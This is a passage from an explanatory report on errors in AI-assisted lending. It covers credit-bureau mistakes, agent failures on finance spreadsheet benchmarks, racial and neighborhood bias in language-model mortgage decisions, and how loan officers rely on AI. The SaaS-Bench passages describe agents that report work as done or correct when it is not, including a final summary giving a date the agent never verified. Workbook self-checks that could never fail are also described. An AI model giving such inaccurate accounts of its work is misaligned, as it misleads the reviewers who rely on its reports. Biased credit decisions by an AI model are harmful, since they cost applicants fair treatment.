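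This right covers the facts in the file, not the lender's judgment of them. It was also of little use against Equifax's coding error, which left the facts in people's reports unchanged.

In practice, a disputed record may get little investigation beyond asking the company that supplied it. Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. The CFPB found that for most disputes about debts, Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes and sent them, with any supporting documents, to the company that had supplied the record, which replied with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without any review, even when the consumer's documents contradicted it. Its staff did not look at most of the documents people uploaded.

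Deleted errors could also come back. Equifax generally blocked a deleted debt from reappearing only if certain details in the new record matched the old ones almost exactly. If a creditor sold the debt to a collection company, the new owner could report it again and get past the block. Errors can also remain after the software is fixed. Another coding mistake in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected the code by 12 April but kept removing the duplicates until at least November.

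People who complain to the CFPB about a credit bureau may get less help than they used to. ProPublica analysed the regulator's complaint data and found that by October 2025 the credit bureau TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Part of the fall could be due to a change in the complaints, since 5 million people complained about the three big bureaus that year.

Correcting a credit report doesn't reopen a decision that a lender has already made. The consumer can name lenders that received the report in the previous six months, and the bureau must notify them of the correction. The disputes section of the law doesn't require those lenders to reconsider, so the applicant may have to apply again. The correction also doesn't change a model that a bank has already trained on the wrong record.

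After the coding error, Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that lowered customers' rates to match the correct scores. Dozens did so, and Pennsylvania's attorney general could only encourage the others. The letter from Congress mentions lenders that were trying to let rejected applicants reapply, but interest rates had risen in the meantime.

In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over miscalculated credit scores, while denying liability, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Kiplinger lists the final hearing for 22 January 2027.

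Before legal fees and other costs, each person would get $25 if all 4 million claimed, or $250 if a tenth of them did. Everyone with a valid claim receives an equal share, whether they were denied a mortgage because of the wrong score or were unaffected by it.

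## Errors the AI adds when it processes the data

Even if the clerk types the shop's revenue correctly and every document in the file is accurate, the AI system can still produce a wrong recommendation. How it goes wrong depends on the kind of system.

A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as revenue, debts and years in business, and returns a probability, such as a 4% chance of default. Even when a shop's figures are accurate, the model can be wrong because an important fact isn't on the list. For example, a shop that is about to lose its main customer gets the same score as one with a hundred steady customers if their figures match. The model may also be out of date, for example if its training data come from years when borrowing was cheap. A single default doesn't reveal either problem, because 4 in every 100 shops with this score are expected to default even if the model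 is right. If 80 out of 1,000 default instead of 40, the bank can tell that the model is wrong, but only after it has made the loans.

A language-model agent uses the technology behind chatbots to open files, read text, fill in forms and write formulas, sometimes over hundreds of steps. It can misread a figure on an accurate tax return, or read it correctly but put it in the wrong place, and its later steps then build on the mistake. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SaaS-Bench*, a test of agents in office software, that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 12 parts right has only a 54% chance of getting all 12 right, if the mistakes are independent.

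*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) says that language models are not a standard tool for scoring borrowers and are usually less accurate than established models at making predictions from tables of figures. But researchers have proposed using them to extract facts from text for a scoring model. If the language model misread a document, the error would reach the loan officer as part of a score that looked ordinary.

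### Spreadsheets that look finished

In October 2026 the benchmark MBABench-2.0 tested how well agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes 101 tasks written by finance experts, such as valuing a company or scheduling debt repayments. The agent gets a workbook with instructions, data and questions, and a house style guide, then has to build the financial model and answer the questions. The longest task would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours.

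To pass, an agent must answer every question correctly and break very few of 128 other rules about things such as labels, units and readable formulas. The best of more than 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Some workbooks failed even though their numbers were right, so accuracy is a better measure of errors than the pass rate. The most accurate agent got all the answers right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and on 45% of the hard ones. The 45% is rough because there were only 20 hard tasks and each agent tried them once.

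The researchers sorted the workbooks with wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Technical or delivery failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
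| No sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, while building and delivery errors caused 13%. Among the eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but no fewer errors of reading or judgment.

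In *BankerToolBench* (2026), an earlier test of investment banking tasks, errors in code and formulas were by contrast the largest category for all nine models, at 41% to 72% of failures. The two benchmarks classify errors differently, so this doesn't prove that the main type of error has changed. But GPT-5.4, which had the smallest share of code errors in the earlier test, also had the largest share of reasoning errors.

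Misreadings are hard for a reviewer to catch because the workbook still adds up. Suppose a company pays 100,000 a month in salaries, in two equal payments, and the agent enters each payment as 100,000. The monthly payroll becomes 200,000, which lowers the forecast profit, the cash balance and the value of the company. Every cell has a number, the formulas work and the balance sheet balances. To find the error, the reviewer has to reread the instructions or compare the payroll with an outside figure, such as last year's accounts.

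The checks that agents build into their own workbooks often don't help. In one case, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast fell between the lowest and highest values from those years. This check could never fail, because an average always falls within that range. In dozens of workbooks, the overall error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. A reviewer could rebuild the model independently, but that would use up much of the time the agent saved.

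A second reviewer, or a second AI system, may misread the instructions in the same way as the first. On one task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for a cash movement of 26.4 million. Unclear wording may have partly caused the error, but instructions in a busy bank are unlikely to be much clearer.

AI agents also make errors when they work with real company files. *FINCH* (December 2025) is a benchmark of 172 finance and accounting workflows, many of them taken from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the failed American energy company. Human graders passed 38.4% of GPT 5.1 Pro's attempts. The pass rate was 44.3% for workflows with one or two tasks and 23.5% for longer ones. Agents often retrieved the wrong data from irregular spreadsheets.

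Newer models score much higher on some other spreadsheet tests. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 76.67% and GPT-6 Astra at 71.70%. But GPT-6 Astra passed only 16% of MBABench-2.0, so a bank can't judge an agent by its score without knowing what counted as success. File size also affects scores. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which tests models on questions about existing spreadsheets, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% overall but 55% on a large file covering 152 companies.

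### A customer of the wrong type

An agent's early choice can also cause errors in records it creates later. In one SaaS-Bench task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter the company Arcturus Digital as a customer in an accounting program. The company's contact person was Elena Vasquez.

1. The agent typed Vasquez's first and last names into the customer form. In this program, a customer with a personal name is an individual, even if the form also names a company.
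2. The program asked for a display name and offered only versions of Vasquez's name. The agent chose one, and its log recorded that it had created the customer Arcturus Digital.
3. The agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to this customer.
4. About 50 steps later, it opened a balance report, which showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000. The log then marked the accounting work as done.

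The automatic grader found no company customer named Arcturus Digital. The missing customer accounted for one lost point out of 33, and the invoices, payment and balance that depended on it accounted for another nine. The ten-point loss may overstate the damage, since a bookkeeper could probably move the records to the right customer. Until then, anyone who searched the accounts for the company would find no debt.

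Six of the nine models compared on this task failed to create the company customer. The other three created it but got some of the later financial records wrong.

In another task, the agent dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It noted the mistake in its log and planned a correction, but never checked that the correction had worked. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have been worse off than one who had no summary and had to open the bill.

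The best models completed only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%) in full. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and newer agents probably do better. The 54% calculation is also too pessimistic when errors share a cause, because the errors then cluster in fewer tasks. More tasks have no errors, but the ones that go wrong have several.

### Different answers for different groups

A language model may also give different answers about two applicants with the same finances. Researchers test for this by changing one detail of an application and comparing the results.

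*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models that were current in July 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applications. Each application appeared once with a Black applicant and once with a white one. When the prompt included income, debts and credit score, all five models quoted higher average interest rates for the Black applicants, with gaps of 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. The paper cites a gap of 0.065 points in real American lending after similar controls. On the average loan of $285,000, a gap of 0.32 points costs about $900 a year.

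When the researchers replaced race with the name of a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students, the gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.16 points. One model, given only a credit score and the applicant's race, quoted Black applicants rates 0.97 points lower.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether changing the neighborhood on a mortgage application changes an AI model's decision. The study used 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models assessed each application twice, once with its real neighborhood and once with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models refused more applications with the minority neighborhoods. In the most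 extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York state, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighborhood was changed to a mostly white one.

The fourth model, from Mistral, refused nearly equal shares but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, 51.3% of those from Hispanic areas and 7.7% of those from white areas got "other" as a reason, which gives an applicant little to act on.

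A model adapted for finance cited credit history as a reason for refusal more often when the applicant came from a minority neighborhood, although the prompt contained no credit history. A loan officer could catch this error by checking whether the file supports the stated reason. But the officer can't detect a gap in refusal rates from one application, so the bank has to run matched pairs of applications through the model to find it.

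Telling the models to be fair did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighborhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

In 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, reported on 1,500 pairs of simulated applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. They mainly used Google's Gemma 3 and repeated the core tests on other models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They found no gap in approvals, but the models' internal calculations still differed by race. When they amplified that difference in the middle of the calculation, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. Approval rates that are equal in a test may therefore become unequal if someone modifies the model.

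Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested in all three studies, showed a large gap for neighborhoods, a small one for stated race and none for names. The neighborhood study left out credit scores, so the model may have relied more on where people live. A bank that tests a model with names alone could miss a problem with addresses. None of the studies tested the strongest current models or included a loan officer who could overrule the AI.

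### How AI weighs human advice

A loan officer might add a note that the owner's family will help in a bad month. If a language model combines that note with a computer-generated score, the result depends partly on how much weight the model gives to human advice.

In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had an agent based on ChatGPT-4 combine two predictions into one. The prompt described the sources as human, machine learning or unidentified, and gave their errors from the previous round. The researchers measured each prediction's weight by how close the final answer was to it. Describing a source as human lowered its weight by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, while describing it as machine learning made no clear difference.

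The effect is small. The paper also concludes that human errors reduced the weight more than machine errors did, but its regression shows nearly equal reductions. When both sources made large errors, the agent's stated trust in them did not clearly differ, so asking a model how much it trusts an adviser may not reveal how it uses the advice.

Newer models seem less biased. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet on one of them. The researchers tested eight models in mid-2024 and six newer ones, from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families, in January 2026. Their regression results imply roughly these chances of picking the better source on a typical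 task:

| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The remaining preference for algorithms in 2026 was statistically borderline (p = 0.06). In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged flawed arguments much the same way whether they were labeled as human-written or AI-written. The label swayed the 505 human participants more. These experiments did not involve loan files, where a note about family support, unlike the score, has no track record.

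### When many lenders share a model

An applicant whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model with the same data and cutoff, and follow its advice, all five will refuse one in ten. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the general point that trying elsewhere gives much less protection when shared models lead to correlated errors.

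A shared data supplier can have the same effect even if the banks use different models, as when Equifax sent out wrong scores in 2022. If a shared model underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, all five banks will make too many restaurant loans and lose money on the defaults at about the same time.

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data from employers that bought models from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied four times, 10% got no recommendation from any model. Few of them had applied to different employers that used the same model, so most of this evidence concerns related models rather than identical ones.

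Models from different companies can make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom every firm was right to reject. Lenders should also all refuse a borrower who can't repay, so a high rate of shared refusals doesn't prove shared error. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) challenges the claim that using a single algorithm raises the risk of people being shut out of every opportunity. To settle the question for lending, researchers would need to know how many of the people whom every bank refused would have repaid.

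Loan officers can make a shared model less harmful if they judge cases independently. If an officer at each of the five banks reverses 40% of the wrong refusals, the share of good applicants whom all five refuse falls from 10% to about 0.8%. The share would fall less if all five officers saw the same incomplete file.

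## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Loan officers can correct a model's mistakes only if they judge cases for themselves, and the way banks usually present a recommendation makes that harder.

### How agreement becomes the easy choice

In the shop loan, the officer sees a recommendation to approve before forming an opinion, then reads the file with that answer in mind. A revenue of 840,000 seems to explain the recommendation, so the officer has little reason to look further. Approving takes one click, while refusing means opening the tax return, writing a justification and perhaps getting a manager's signature, with dozens of other files waiting.

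Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed automation bias to limited attention and found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are under mental load.

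Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as the officer did with the shop loan. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose an AI summary of an applicant's bank statements lists two late payments but leaves out monthly transfers to a private lender. An officer who checks only the two late payments will miss the private loan.

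A bank can look for errors of commission by rechecking recommendations that officers accepted. Errors of omission are harder to find because there is no wrong advice to look up. To find them, someone has to reread a sample of files from the beginning without the AI's summary.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to compare whether the AI was right with whether the reviewer followed it.

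| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision | False override |
| AI is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

This doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. An officer who approves the shop loan might have approved it without the AI. Researchers therefore usually ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, and 20 of them used this procedure.

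It allows researchers to calculate two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as formulas:

- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a correct answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

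Suppose two loan officers each review the same 100 loan applications and approve or refuse each one. The AI's recommendation is right on 80 of them. Each officer alone would be right on 70, including 60 that the AI also gets right. That leaves 20 applications where only the AI is right, 10 where only the officer is right, and 10 where both are wrong.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (out of 20) | 18 | 10 |
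| Keeps a correct judgment against wrong advice (out of 10) | 8 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 0% |
| Switches to the AI's answer after disagreeing (out of 30) | 20 | 20 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 86 | 70 |

Each officer agrees with the AI on 90 files and gives way in 20 of 30 disagreements. Officer A does better than either the AI or an officer alone, while Officer B does worse than the AI alone and no better than he would without it. A manager who tracked only how often they agreed or gave way would think they were equally good reviewers.

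Asking the officers how much they trust the system wouldn't solve the problem. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often (r = .425), but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in their behavior. Even if the officers' answers matched their behavior perfectly, they would only predict how often each officer follows the AI, which is the same for Officers A and B.

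The two rates leave out the 10 files where the officer and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. The shop loan is probably this kind of case, since an officer who saw a revenue of 840,000 might well have approved it without any advice. Officer A's relative self-reliance is 80%, but A catches only 8 of the AI's 20 errors, a catch rate of 40%. A bank needs the catch rate to estimate how many errors remain after review.

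Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may also make them look more independent in a study than they are at work. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that committing to an answer first reduces over-reliance. An officer whose screen opens with the recommendation doesn't take that step.

### 2,784 people checking company figures

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment on how people check AI output, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. On each screen, the worker saw a table from a report and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the errors.

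Each worker saw ten tables. The first three AI answers were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which had wrong answers. Half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

The workers who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The paper's abstract stresses that they accepted more wrong answers. Overall they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A bank that makes officers write a reason for every override should probably also expect fewer overrides, both good and bad.

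Neither accuracy figure is impressive. Someone who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57%.

The type of error mattered much more than the extra work.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions on the screen | 31% |

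The shop's revenue also had two swapped digits, but these workers had the correct figure in front of them. The loan officer would have to open the tax return to find it.

The workers struggled most with a correct figure from the phone maker BlackBerry, which 79% of them rejected. To recognise that it was correct, they had to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. So a lack of knowledge can lead people to reject good answers as well as accept bad ones.

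Starting with three wrong answers did not make people noticeably more careful later. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either, though at £0.75 it may have been too small. People spent about as long on wrong answers as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds.

Some of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference. Their advantage also depended on an AI that was wrong more than half the time.

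### Experts at their own work

Most experiments on automation bias use people who don't do the task for a living. Only two of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people with experience with the subject or AI, so applying the results to loan officers is risky.

Ziadeh and Knoche examined why studies of automation bias disagree. By their count, nine studies found it and four did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs. Among the studies that did find bias, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and two used experts on unfamiliar tasks, such as having medical participants label articles by topic. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These groups add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the exact counts are unreliable, but it is fairly clear that experts showed weaker bias, or none,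 on tasks that resembled their jobs.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the online workers had too little incentive to check the AI properly. This may be partly right, but people in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most of the simple errors and few of those that they had to understand the definitions to catch. Experts may do better largely because they know what a wrong answer looks like. An experienced officer who knows what small shops in the area usually earn might question a revenue of 840,000.

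Military training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public did an identification task with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong about an easy case, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after accounting for differences such as age and trust in AI.

Ziadeh and Knoche found that people seek more help from AI when they have to predict the future from incomplete information. A loan officer has to do this when deciding whether a shop will repay, but not when checking its revenue against a tax return. The same officer may therefore be good at catching typing errors and still defer too much to an AI's prediction about whether a borrower will default.

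In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested experts during real decisions. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted which applicants a selective American university would admit. The models' scores, from 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

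If the officers had relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was displayed should have had a clear advantage. They were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, on a base of about 4%, and this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1, and a rise that large would mean roughly a quarter more admissions.

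The experiment also can't show whether the officers were good at spotting wrong scores, because an officer who ignored every score would also have been unaffected by the wrong ones. The university used the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers also read recommendation letters, which were not part of the models' input. A loan officer who sees "approve" and little else is in a very different position.

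Lee and colleagues describe other field studies with mixed results. In one, child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the system displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But judges in Kentucky overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. None of these studies involved loans, though officers at a Chinese small-business lender improved on an AI's recommendations.

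### Showing how confident the AI is

One possible remedy is to show reviewers how sure the AI is about each case, so they can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases, then made 40 predictions and could switch to the AI's answer each time. Some were shown how often the AI was right about similar people.

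Showing people how confident the AI was led them to rely on it more when its confidence was above 80%, whereas without this information they used its answer about equally often whether it was confident or not. Their trust was better calibrated as a result, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The cases that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people working alone were right 65% of the time. People were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level, so knowing when to doubt it was of little use to them.

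A loan officer may make better decisions than the AI. Suppose the AI is only 60% confident about each of 100 files and gets 60 right. An officer who would get 55 right alone loses five correct decisions by ignoring the AI, but one who knows the borrowers well and would get 70 right gains ten.

Later research on confidence has also produced mixed results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a medical study in which showing confidence improved diagnoses, but in its own question-answering experiment, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people's acceptance of AI answers depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

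A confidence score would probably have made things worse with the shop loan. The AI calculates the score from the data it has, so a revenue of 840,000 might produce very high confidence that the loan is safe. An officer who focused on low-confidence files would then spend even less time on this one.

### Showing the AI's reasons

Banks could also show officers why the AI made a recommendation. These reasons can help if they expose a mistake, but they may make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

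In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 online participants. For each of 12 cars, participants judged whether it was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time in the experiment.

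On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. Taking the AI's advice therefore lowered the average score by about 0.4 correct answers.

People who saw explanations found the AI somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it was more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the result. Both views were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these switches. The researchers conclude that explanations can help people notice errors but also make them more likely to defer to the AI.

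The evidence for the whole chain of effects is fairly weak. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's trust or their sense of who was responsible, which they measured after the task. People who had switched often may therefore have rated the AI highly to justify switching. The direct link between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was small (r = .105) and could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

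Other experiments suggest that explanations help people accept good advice more than they help them reject bad advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected relative AI reliance (accepting correct advice) but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance (rejecting incorrect advice). In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people rightly accepted or rejected advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made no clear difference to how often people overrode the AI when it was wrong, which was 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

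Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's prediction, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw its explanation. Their accuracy was no higher than with the prediction alone. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, explanations improved neither calibration nor accuracy, though only nine people saw them.

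People rely on AI more appropriately when its explanations give them something they can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A study described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when explanations cited sources or when wrong explanations contained visible contradictions.

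For the shop loan, the AI might explain that it recommended approval mainly because of high revenue. On its own, this explanation repeats the clerk's mistake as an argument for the loan. The officer can find the mistake in seconds if the explanation links to the page of the tax return that shows 480,000.

None of the experiments on confidence and explanations described here tested loan officers or other finance professionals at work. The income and car-price tasks come closest to finance because both involve estimating amounts of money. Checking emissions figures resembles one part of an analyst's job. All three tasks were done by online workers.

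### When distrust becomes the problem

Warning reviewers to trust the AI less might reduce the number of wrong recommendations they accept, but it could also lead them to trust it too little. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces concern about both too much and too little trust to the 1980s and 1990s, when researchers blamed some accidents on operators who had distrusted their control systems.

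Algorithm aversion often begins when people see a system make a mistake. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make errors tended to prefer a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate.

The distrust can spread to tasks that the AI does well. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. They gave participants a simple rule for one crop but not for the other, and let them hand either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people used it less for the easier one, even though its predictions for that crop were still the best possible. A loan officer who has seen the AI misjudge restaurants might start to doubt its good advice about shops.

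The spillover didn't always reduce trust. When the AI made errors on the easy crop, people sometimes used it more for the hard one, perhaps because they felt less able to manage the hard crop without help.

General warnings don't reliably make people better at telling good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person test of three measures: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied an answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make them more accurate.

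The harm from such a warning depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan files, the AI's recommendation was wrong for 200, and an officer who mostly deferred to it made 180 wrong decisions. Suppose a warning makes this officer override one more file in every hundred, regardless of whether the AI is right. The officer then corrects two more errors but also overrides 98 more correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises to 276.

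In Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the seven AI answers were wrong, so rejecting more of them indiscriminately would have improved accuracy slightly. That is a reason not to conclude from the experiment that banks should hire AI sceptics as loan officers.

Some people may not treat a warning as a reason for caution. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), AI disclaimers did not make people more cautious than disclaimers in other fields did. One person said the disclaimer made the information more believable because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The study relied on people's own reports of their trust, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that records their decisions.

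A more specific warning could avoid some of these problems. For example, the screen could show that a clerk typed in the shop's revenue and that nobody has compared it with the tax return. The officer would then know what to check, and would have no new reason to doubt the AI's advice on other files. But officers might soon stop reading the message if it appeared on every file.

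## When loan officers improve on the AI's recommendation

To improve on an AI's recommendations, loan officers need to have information about the applicant that the AI lacks, or notice its mistakes. If they just distrust the AI, they will reject good advice along with bad. Several studies have measured how well loan officers at real lenders improve on AI recommendations.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

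*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Its loan officers made every decision until 2020, and an AI system made them on its own from 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the company also wanted customers for whom soft information was likely to matter.

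An application now goes through four steps:

1. A customer officer helps the applicant fill in the form and collects information about the business.
2. The AI system combines this with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the national credit registry. It recommends approval or refusal, and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it recommends refusal.
3. A randomly assigned loan officer talks online with the applicant and the customer officer for about 30 minutes.
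4. The loan officer decides whether to lend and on what terms, and writes down the reasons.

The interview gives the officer information from outside the file. If the shop owner from the first example had mentioned revenue of 480,000 in an interview, the officer would have had reason to question the 840,000 on the screen.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Each loan is a credit line, which the borrower can draw on as needed. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of the loans.

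| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers lent more money, for longer and at lower rates, and the company earned an estimated 1,044 yuan more per loan. The average gain was only 0.21% of the amount borrowed, or about 210 yuan per 100,000. The officers' changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

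### Supportive daughters and a screen in the meeting room

The researchers searched the officers' notes and the company's records for patterns in when officers added value. The last column below compares loans with each feature to loans without it. Differences are in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so +0.46 means 460 yuan more profit per 100,000 lent.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
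|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
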